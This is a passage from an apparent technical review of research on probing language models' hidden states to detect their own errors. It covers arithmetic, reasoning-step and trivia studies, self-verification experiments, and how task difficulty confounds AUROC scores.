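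Ghasemabadi and Niu also used a network trained on Qwen3-1.7B to judge larger models in the same family. On the math answers of Qwen3-4B-Thinking it reached 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a network trained on the 4-billion-parameter model itself. They call the transferred network a reward model, meaning a model that scores other models' outputs, which suggests that the 1.7-billion-parameter model processed the larger model's answers as text. If so, most of the signal was available to a smaller model given only the text of the answer. This makes Gnosis convenient for judging other models, but it weakens the case that Gnosis detects information found only in the computation that produced the mistake.

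### An addition problem and its correct answer

One advantage of arithmetic over trivia is that the correct answer is a number, so a probe can try to read out that number as well as whether the model got it right. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, additions such as 327 + 471, with sums below 1,000. They read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token is the hundreds digit. The model made 3,329 mistakes on 319,972 problems, or about 1%, and all but one of them involved the hundreds digit.

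Sun and colleagues collected 800 problems, about half of them with wrong answers, and trained several kinds of probe on 70% of them. One kind uses the fact that the hidden states for the different digits lie roughly on a circle. It projects the hidden state x onto a plane with two weight vectors and converts the angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x), digit = 10θ / 2π

For example, an angle of 108 degrees is three tenths of a full circle, so it gives the digit 3. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line and rounded to the nearest one did poorly in every layer. The circular probe worked about as well as probes with many more parameters.

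They then used these probes in three steps:

1. They trained a probe to predict the digit the model was about to write. In the last four or five of the model's 26 layers, its accuracy was around 92%.
2. They trained a second probe to predict the correct digit, on the same problems. This also exceeded 90% in the late layers. Since the model was wrong on about half the problems, a probe that merely copied the model's intended digit would have been right only about half the time.
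3. They compared the two predictions and flagged an error whenever they differed. This detector and several variants, including a single network trained directly on right and wrong answers, were mostly more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%.

A probe that can find the two numbers being added might do the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, where accuracy was already between 88% and 100%. If the probes were adding, they should have found the sum there too, but they could recover it only much later in the network. This does not fully rule out addition by the probes, because later layers may hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe refines but the model does not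 fully use.

This is stronger evidence than a probe that outputs only "right" or "wrong" would provide, because recognising that a problem is hard is not enough to work out its answer. However, the errors may follow a pattern that the probe could exploit. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the model writes 2,745 where the sum is 2,645. If most mistakes were one too high in the hundreds place and occurred on recognisable kinds of sum, such as those with a difficult carry, a probe could learn to subtract one from the intended digit in those cases without finding any representation of the correct answer.

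The researchers built the comparison into the mismatch detector. The detector closely resembles the comparator of control theory, and also Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a second reading can contradict the one behind the choice. But nothing in the experiment indicates that Gemma itself computes the difference between the digit it is about to write and the correct one, and it still writes the wrong digit.

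High accuracy on a balanced set is also a poor guide to how the detector would perform in ordinary use. Suppose it catches 95% of errors and passes 95% of correct sums. In 10,000 additions with the natural error rate of about 1%, it would catch 95 of the 100 errors but also flag 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, so only about one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

The detectors also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the word problems. When the model reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector (this time trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers) was 72% accurate, compared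 with 50% for guessing. The basic findings also held for the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 and for a mixture of addition and subtraction.

In a last experiment, the researchers used the detector to prompt the model to correct its errors. The detector at layer 25 flagged 200 of 685 reasoning steps, and 178 of those were real errors. After each flagged step, the researchers added a message telling the model that the step looked suspicious and asking it to redo the calculation. The model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. When a more forceful message said the step was "definitely wrong", the model corrected only 16 errors and made one correct step wrong. Locating an error was therefore much easier than getting the model to fix it, even though information about the right digit was apparently present when the model first did the calculation.

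### Answers along the way

Reasoning models often produce several intermediate answers in a long trace before giving a final one, and they could evaluate and act on each of these. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six such models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace wherever a word like "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new line of reasoning, then merged chunks until each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answers and compared them with the correct ones. A probe then predicted whether each answer was correct from the final layer's activations at the last token of its chunk. The probe could have one hidden layer, but a linear one often did as well.

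For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems, 0.80 on problems from AIME (an American mathematics competition) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The AUROC was generally higher for larger models. For the 32-billion-parameter version based on Qwen, it was above 0.9 on AIME, although that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

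Zhang and colleagues also measured the probes' expected calibration error. This measure groups a probe's outputs into bands and averages the gap in each band between the predicted chance of being right and the share of answers that were right. The error was 0.1 or less in most cases, and 0.03 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. When they applied the MATH probe to AIME, the calibration error rose to 0.28, while the AUROC fell only to 0.76. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers were correct on MATH and 35% on AIME, which probably explains much of the rise in calibration error. The probe still ranked the answers fairly well, but it had learned its probabilities from easier problems. Anyone who wanted to use such a probe to estimate the chance of success would have to recalibrate it for each kind of task.

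The probe could also save computation. Zhang and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems and stopped it at the first intermediate answer with at least an 85% chance of being correct according to the probe. This cut the number of generated tokens by about 24%, with an accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% for the full traces. With a 90% cutoff, accuracy did not fall and the saving was 19%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate than using the probe (82.5% compared with 87.4%) for about the same amount of computation.

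Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but do not use this information efficiently. The saving from stopping early does show that the models often continue after the probe is confident, but the probe may be detecting easy questions rather than correct answers. A probe that detected only easy questions would also stop the model early on those and let it continue on hard ones, which would be enough to beat a fixed cutoff. A model that keeps checking has not necessarily failed to use a signal that its answer is correct, since its training may have rewarded a second check regardless.

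### How early the outcome is predictable

The signal appears before the answer does, which should not happen if it is an evaluation of a finished answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from earlier paragraphs of each chunk to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. Accuracy rose quickly to about 65% over the first tenth of the chunk, stayed nearly flat, with about 69% at the halfway mark, and rose again over the last tenth to a peak of 79%. Always predicting "correct" would be right about 77% of the time if the share of correct answers was the same as in the main experiment, so these accuracies are less impressive than they sound. The AUROC, which that strategy cannot improve, also rose as the answer approached. We would expect the late rise if the model starts with a forecast and gathers more information about its answer while working it out.

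Gnosis also came close to its best performance when given only the first 40% of a response, though Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it only on complete responses. But the first 40% of a long reasoning trace may already include one or two candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues found about six chunks per MATH problem that contained an answer. As with Kirin's truncated logic solutions, a probe on part of a trace may be checking an answer already there.

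David (2025) reports the most extreme result in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David trained linear probes on the final layer of Qwen3-8B after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens of reasoning, up to 512, using 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe predicted eventual success with an AUROC of 0.84. David interprets this as an early self-assessment by the model. But by then the model has produced no answer and can have done almost no mathematics, so the hidden states must mainly reflect the question.

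The two groups of problems make it possible to estimate how much difficulty contributes. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A score that said nothing except which group a problem belonged to would therefore place 82% of the failures in the hard group and 73% of the successes in the easy group. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

(0.82 + 0.73) / 2 ≈ 0.77

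The probe's 0.84 is only modestly better. Its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected something beyond the two labels. But problems within a group also vary in difficulty, and David's design has only one attempt at each problem.

David limited each response to 512 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), which imposed no such limit at training time, reports that the same model solved 92.4% of the paper's MATH problems on the first attempt with thinking mode turned off. Many of the failures David recorded may therefore be solutions cut off by the token limit, as Kirin found with another model. A probe could then score well by predicting that the solution would be long.

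David explains why the probe's performance, measured across all the problems still in progress, declined as the traces grew longer. The easy problems finished first, and only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at 512 tokens. These were mostly hard problems, on which the probe was always less accurate. Within each difficulty group, its accuracy stayed nearly constant as the traces grew. Any study that follows a signal along a run has to account for this, because the runs that reach later steps are not a random sample of those that began.

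### Scoring every step

A final answer can be wrong because of one bad step, so some researchers label the steps. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve 10,800 math problems three times each, writing every step on its own line. A judge model, given the reference answer, then marked each step as correct or incorrect. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 in one version and Qwen3-8B itself in another. The probe, called ReProbe, is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. It takes the hidden states from all layers at every token of a step, averages what it computes across those tokens, and estimates the probability that the step is correct.

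They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong steps that get flagged, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, this measure has a chance level that depends on how common errors are, so these scores cannot be compared with the AUROCs above. If 17% of the steps are wrong, random flagging scores about 0.17.

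Averaged over eight datasets, random flagging scored 0.278 for Qwen3-8B. The best training-free method based on the model's output probabilities or on agreement among its samples scored 0.326. ReProbe scored 0.604 with labels from Qwen3-8B and 0.582 with labels from DeepSeek-R1. Ni and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade reasoning steps from the text. The best of these, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.565. It scored slightly higher than ReProbe on math (0.514 against 0.498) and lower on the other tasks (0.595 against 0.667).

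Those other tasks are planning problems and general-knowledge questions, and ReProbe was trained only on math. This contrasts with the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found. The difference could arise because ReProbe uses all layers and many tokens, is nonlinear, and judges reasoning the model has written out. Mistakes in written-out reasoning may resemble one another across subjects more than mistakes in recalling facts do. ReProbe may also have learned what faulty reasoning looks like as text, since hidden states encode text in detail.

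ReProbe's advantage over reward models was less consistent when the models reasoned freely in their thinking mode. Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step and used the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. For Qwen3-1.7B, ReProbe scored 0.447 and the best reward model scored 0.427. For Qwen3-32B, the reward model scored higher, with 0.613 to ReProbe's 0.585.

To find the tokens the probe relies on most, they also replaced each token's hidden-state features, one token at a time, with the average over the whole response and measured how much the probe's score changed. The last token mattered most in about 40% of steps, and a full stop mattered most in about 27%. This fits the idea that the model updates an assessment when it completes a step. A less interesting explanation is that attention heads collect a summary of the sentence at punctuation tokens, and the probe makes its prediction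 from that summary.

Choosing among several attempts at the same problem is a harder test, because the attempts all face the same difficulty. Ni and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem (five for planning) and kept the one that ReProbe rated highest. With the self-labelled probe, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 59.8% for a single attempt to 62.3%. Perfect selection would have reached 72.1%, so the probe achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. The best reward models reached 61.5%. These gains are small compared with the scores for detecting wrong steps, which suggests that a probe can do well across many problems and still be fairly weak at identifying which attempt at one problem succeeded.

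ReProbe was more useful during the reasoning. At each step of a beam search, the program samples five continuations of each of five partial solutions and keeps the five that the probe rates highest. On the seven datasets where Ni and colleagues tried this, the probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged 76.6%, compared with 71.6% for the best reward model and about 67.6% for single attempts. DeepSeek-R1 also graded most of the final answers, so the probe might have learned some of its grading biases. GSM8K avoids this problem because answers there had to match the correct number exactly. On that dataset, beam search reached 98.8% with the probe and 95.4% with the best reward model, compared with 95.6% for single attempts.

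## Experiments in which a model judges its own answer

Most of the probes described so far were trained to predict whether the model's answer matched an answer key. Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer was right, which gives each answer a second label. The two labels often agree, so a probe that seems to detect errors may only be predicting the model's own judgement.

### Answering, checking and answering again

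Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first gave a short answer, with no reasoning allowed, and picked one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers gave Gemma the question and its answer, and had it judge whether the answer was correct, Y or N. They then gave it the question, its answer and its verdict, and had it answer the question again. GPT-4o graded the first and final answers against the reference.

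The program used greedy decoding. With random sampling, Gemma might have first drawn an answer to which it assigned low probability, then improved just by drawing again. Greedy decoding rules this out, so a better second answer has to come from something that differs between the prompts. It could come from an evaluation of the first answer, which Kumaran and colleagues were looking for, or from reasoning, which the first prompt forbade but the second answers often contained.

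The researchers read the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, in the prompt that asks for a verdict. Gemma attends only to earlier tokens, so this hidden state can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request to verify, which comes next. If the hidden state contains an evaluation, Gemma computed it without using that request. However, Gemma is reading its answer in a new prompt, so this is not the hidden state it had while producing the answer. The new prompt also leaves out the earlier confidence rating.

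Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Its verdicts were lenient: it endorsed 98% of its right answers and also 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues summarise this with a sensitivity measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.68) about 0.47, so d′ is about 1.6, or 1.67 before rounding the shares. Verdicts unrelated to correctness would give 0. Gemma can therefore tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but it says Y so readily that it flagged only 540 of its 1,764 errors.

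Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as incorrect and 27% of those it had judged correct. In both cases, the new answer was right only about a third of the time.

### What the line break predicts

A linear probe at the line break, in layer 30 of 62, predicted Gemma's coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of other predictors, which used the answer's token probabilities, the stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness, reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715, and token probabilities barely predicted the verdict. These results support Kumaran and colleagues' view that the verdict draws on a second-order signal, partly separate from the one that selected the answer.

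These scores measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, though, and the verdict is often wrong. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the logit margin between Y and N but at only 0.46 with correctness. The endorsement rates above imply that the verdict itself correlates with correctness at about 0.45, so on this measure the probe predicts correctness no better than the verdict does. It would help little in finding the roughly 1,200 errors that Gemma endorsed.

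Gemma's hidden state contains some doubt that is missing from its verdict. Among the errors Gemma endorsed, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would later change anyway with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the other predictors.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) tests how Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 7B respond when a user challenges their answers. Probes trained to predict which wrong answers the model would correct also predicted which right answers it would abandon, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.69 when replies were cut short. Part of what looks like error detection in these models is therefore a general tendency to switch answers.

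Most of the findings held up in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which endorsed 50.4% of its errors. The probe predicted its verdicts with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.860 for the other predictors. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed the "neutral" cases because Gemma almost never revised the others. In those cases, stated confidence barely predicted the verdict (AUROC 0.534), but the probe reached 0.868.

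A probe trained on these sentence pairs predicted verdicts on trivia very well (0.934), but a probe trained on trivia did poorly on the sentence pairs (0.587). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the sentence-pair probe found a general evaluative feature and that the trivia probe relied on something more specific to trivia.

### Which errors Gemma can fix

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and Kumaran and colleagues used one of the probes to predict which of the new answers would be right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence, token probabilities and the strength of the verdict, combined, did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.475. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct its answer.

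A score of 0.614 is a weak signal, and it may only reflect that some questions are easier to get right on a second try, since the hidden state at the line break also contains information about the question. As a control, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and added the share of correct ones to the other predictors. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer was correct. But the predictors in that analysis already had an AUROC of 0.915, so it must have included many easy cases, such as right answers that Gemma left alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about the 856 changed errors.

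Their other argument is that the weights of the verdict probe were almost exactly perpendicular to those of a probe for how reliably Gemma knows the answer. That would make the two scores independent if the entries of a hidden state varied independently, but the entries don't. *Room to Reconsider* reports that such angles can be misleading, since two directions fitted to randomly shuffled labels still had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 means they point the same way.

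The result on fixable errors did recur. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.679 on 741 changed errors, against 0.575 for the other predictors. On Gemma's neutral sentence pairs, it scored 0.862 against 0.512, but that task has only three labels, so a model that abandons a wrong one has two left to choose from. Probes for fixable errors did not transfer between trivia and sentence pairs in either direction. Any signal here seems to be tied to the knowledge each task requires.

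### Copying and erasing the signal

To find out whether Gemma uses the information at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma could no longer tell what answer it was judging, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on the 1,000 questions in this experiment. They then put back a single hidden state from the undamaged run. Restoring the one at the line break in layer 30 brought d′ up to 0.89, a recovery of

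(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 0.74

Restoring the last token of the answer gave full recovery at layer 15, and restoring the last token of the prompt did so at layer 35. The information apparently starts at the answer, passes through the line break and reaches the end of the prompt before the verdict. Restoring the token right after the line break had no effect at any layer, even though a probe could decode the verdict from it.

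However, when the researchers erased the hidden state at the line break by replacing it with an average, d′ hardly changed (by at most 0.062). Erasing the hidden state at the last answer token reduced d′ to −0.21 in layer 22, but no longer mattered by layer 30. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the answer token's state erased and 0.31 with both erased. So the two positions hold overlapping information, and Gemma does not need the copy at the line break as long as the one at the answer token is intact.

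When the answer was blanked out, Qwen's d′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the remaining sensitivity to the difficulty of the question, which Qwen could still read. If they are right, more than half of Qwen's apparent ability to judge its own answer did not depend on seeing the answer.

The restored hidden state might also have carried the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. An earlier study of Gemma's stated confidence addresses this possibility. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) copied the hidden state at the line break from questions Gemma answered with low confidence into questions it answered with high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell more than it did when the copy came from another high-confidence question. Copying in the opposite direction raised its stated confidence. Steering at the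 line break also shifted the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same interventions had no effect at the token just before the answer, where Gemma predicts the answer's first token. These results are consistent with Gemma computing an evaluation once the answer is present and using it later.

The model's evaluation of its own answer contains more information than a summary of token probabilities. Hidden states at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. However, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the plain average of the answer's log-probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

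### Its own errors and other people's

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers it had not written. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o invent three false answers, or foils: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt called each foil "the candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer | Share endorsed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
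| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 |
| Related but clearly wrong foil | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 |

This result doesn't show that Gemma is biased towards its own work, because its own errors all come from questions it failed, whereas the foils also cover the questions it had answered correctly, which were the majority. A model that knows the right answer can easily reject a foil. The same problem affects the result that a probe predicted whether Gemma would replace a foil with the right answer, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86. For most of those replacements, Gemma only had to repeat its first answer.

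*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using real mistakes from several models. Six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. A statistical model separated the effect of authorship from how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's errors were to all judges.

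All six still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. For example, if a judge accepted 60% of other models' errors (odds of 1.5 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted 78% of its own (odds of about 3.5 to 1).

These results are behavioural and involve no probes, but another of Jin and colleagues' experiments suggests why models favour their own answers. When the models solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, they made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Whatever led a model to the wrong answer is usually still present when it checks, so it can favour its own work without recognising it.

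A detector can be excellent at catching planted mistakes that conflict with facts the model has learned, but still miss the model's own mistakes, which often follow from falsehoods it has learned.

### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asks which of the two labels a correctness probe follows when they disagree. Lu tests four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on math problems and on questions about which actor played a film character.

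Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. The hidden states come from the last token of the answer, before that request. This gives four cells. For Qwen2.5-7B on math, the counts were:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
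| Answer is right | A: 2,139 | B: 168 |
| Answer is wrong | C: 1,719 | D: 588 |

The usual way to find a "correctness direction" is to subtract the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones. If most of the examples are ones on which the model's judgement is accurate, this is close to A − D, writing each letter for its cell's average. Lu splits that difference into two parts:

self-judgement part = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

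correctness part = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

The self-judgement part compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness part compares correct with incorrect answers while holding the model's judgement fixed. The two parts add up to exactly A − D, the ordinary direction, so that direction includes both.

Cells B and C reveal which part dominates. Suppose that correctness moves one entry of the hidden state up or down by 1, and that self-judgement moves another entry up or down by 2. The cell averages are then A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2), and the ordinary direction A − D is (2, 4). A right answer that the model rejects scores

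2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6

and a wrong answer that it endorses scores

2 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 6

The probe gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one. If the effects had been 2 for correctness and 1 for self-judgement, the right answer would have scored 6 and the wrong answer −6.

Lu first tried a direction computed from correctness labels alone, as a researcher who hadn't asked the model to judge its answers would. Lu tested directions from math on films, and vice versa. In all eight combinations of model and transfer, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer to the direction, so differences in difficulty between questions cancelled out. The direction still reflected self-judgement, because models endorse more of their right answers than of their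 wrong ones.

The two separate parts behaved very differently under transfer. The table shows how well the self-judgement part ranks endorsed answers above rejected ones, and how well the correctness part ranks right answers above wrong ones. Both measures use only cells B and C, and each figure is an average over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Learned on → tested on | Self-judgement part | Correctness part |
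|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → math | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → math | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → math | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → math | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In every case, only the self-judgement part was above chance. Even on new questions of the same kind, the correctness part was above chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on math, where it reached 0.693.

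A further analysis by Lu suggests that the transferred correctness part contains a little information about the truth, but that the model's self-judgement outweighs it whenever the two conflict. This would explain the scores below 0.5 without treating the correctness part as a truth detector with its sign reversed. The analysis used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. The transferred correctness part rose with actual correctness, with weights between 0.10 and 0.23, but rose more with self-judgement, with weights between 0.35 and 0.69. For Qwen2.5-7B, going from math to films, the weights were 0.17 and 0.42, so a right but rejected answer gets 0.17 − 0.42 = −0.25 and a wrong but endorsed one gets +0.25.

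Lu checked several other explanations. The gap between the two parts remained after Lu adjusted for the answer's token probabilities and length, and after Lu estimated both directions from differences between answers to the same question. Shuffled labels and random directions did not produce gaps as large. The self-judgement part also transferred to two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA, even though Lu, not the models, supplied the answers. The pattern on those sets remained when Lu replaced Yes and No with the letters X and Y, whichever letter stood for Yes, so it is not just a bias toward answering Yes.

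The sample includes only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only pairs for which the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% on both answers. OLMo-3-7B was often undecided, so only 362 of its 1,584 eligible math pairs met this confidence requirement. Without the requirement, the self-judgement part still beat the correctness part in 228 of 280 combinations of layer, model and transfer, compared with 252 with it.

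Cells B and C are also a harsh test for a probe because they contain only cases in which the model's judgement was wrong. If the model based its judgement on a signal that was usually accurate, these are the cases in which that signal failed. A probe could do badly here and still be right about most answers. But a developer who already has the model's verdict would want a probe precisely for the cases in which the verdict is wrong.

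The patching experiments by Kumaran and colleagues show that Gemma's verdict can draw on an evaluation it has already computed. Lu's data are consistent with this, but they undercut the inference that a signal predicting whether the model will call its answer wrong also predicts whether the answer is wrong. The 0.958 among Gemma's errors supports only the claim that the signal predicts the model's verdict. The 0.614 for fixable errors is weak evidence, though the best in the trivia study, that the signal tracks something closer to whether the answer is actually wrong.

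The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Lu read the last token of the answer, while Kumaran and colleagues read the line break after it, in a model about twice the size of Lu's largest. A correctness signal might be cleaner at the later position. That would be hard to test with Lu's four cells, because Gemma rejected only about 2% of its right answers, which leaves roughly 100 examples for cell B.

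### Errors that resemble knowledge

Some errors may be hard for either kind of probe to detect. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model answer correctly where he worked but may also lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that both answers come from the same recall process, so their hidden states should be similar.

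One study had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong completion, it blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, the study classed the error as associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about the subject. The other errors were classed as unassociated and were closer to guesses. For Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated.

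Probes on the last token of the prompt separated Llama's unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for associated errors. In Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. When the answer's token probability was used instead of a probe, the AUROC in Llama was 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated errors, which is no better than chance.

The number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page predicted Llama's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, so the probe's high scores on these guesses could mostly reflect the subject's obscurity. Associated errors mostly concern well-known subjects, and page views don't predict them (AUROC 0.48). The probe's 0.69 on associated errors may therefore be a better measure of how much information the hidden states contain about error itself.

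This is partly circular, because Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors for depending on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, which made some resemblance inevitable. They also read the hidden states before the answer, when the model could at most have predicted whether it would be right. An evaluation at the line break might still catch such an error. But a check only helps if it draws on different information, and a model that strongly links Obama with Chicago may judge "Chicago" just as plausible when it rereads the answer. Similarly, Fleming and Daw's second-order model can no longer detect errors when its two readings become identical.

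Training did not easily fix the problem either. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new ones, but after training on associated errors it refused only 33%.

A probe can rate a wrong answer as more likely to be correct after the model repeats it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then applied the frozen probe after a user asked the model to answer again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true.

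The rise also appeared on questions outside the probe's training data, but four of the five other models Tran tested did not show it reliably. Tran also applied the frozen probe to text from later in a conversation than any in its training data, which could shift its output for reasons unrelated to truth or persistence.

Of 81 persistent errors, asking again corrected two and starting a fresh chat corrected none, while supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%. When Tran allowed the model to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong and 62% of those it kept getting right. Its choices reflected some doubt about these errors even though the probe's score had risen.

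## Comparing attempts at the same question

Most of the high AUROCs so far come from pooled comparisons, which mix attempts at many questions, so the probes may partly be detecting how hard a question is. Difficulty is a sensible basis for estimating the chance of success, but it doesn't show whether a particular attempt is going well. To find out whether hidden states also contain information about the attempt itself, researchers compare one model's right and wrong attempts at the same question.

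### Splitting the pooled score

AUROC is the share of failure–success pairs that a score puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. Some pairs come from the same question and the rest from different questions, so the pooled score is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the fraction of pairs that come from the same question. If the model gets question 1 right S₁ times and wrong F₁ times, and so on, and the totals are S and F, then

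λ = (S₁F₁ + S₂F₂ + …) / (S × F)

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two tasks from Django, a web framework. A coding agent solved one of them nine times in ten attempts and the other only once. Take a score that never sees the attempts and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

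- In 81 pairs, a success on the easy task meets a failure on the hard one. The score orders all of these correctly.
- In one pair, the only success on the hard task meets the only failure on the easy one, and the score gets the order wrong.
- In 18 pairs, nine for each task, both runs are attempts at the same task. The score ties them, which counts as 9.

The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task it is exactly 0.5, as it must be for any score that depends on the question alone. The formula gives the same total, with λ = 0.18 and a between-task AUROC of 81/82:

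0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90

With fifty tasks of each kind, the pooled score is still 0.90, but only 900 of the 250,000 pairs, or 0.36%, now compare attempts at the same task. Real benchmarks have a similarly small share of such pairs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, sampled many responses to each question from five reasoning models and found that, on average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. One measure of the models' certainty about their tokens had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs, 0.583 on pairs from the same question, and 0.799 on all pairs pooled. Raising only the same-question AUROC to 1 would have added about 0.004 to the pooled figure.

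If there is only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the pooled score contains no comparisons between attempts at the same question. Researchers can then only check whether hidden states improve on a baseline given the question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach, removing the influence of difficulty, problem source, solution length and two features of the answer from a probe's score before computing its AUROC. Such adjustments remove the effect of difficulty only to the extent that the chosen features measure it.

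### Forecasts from the first tokens

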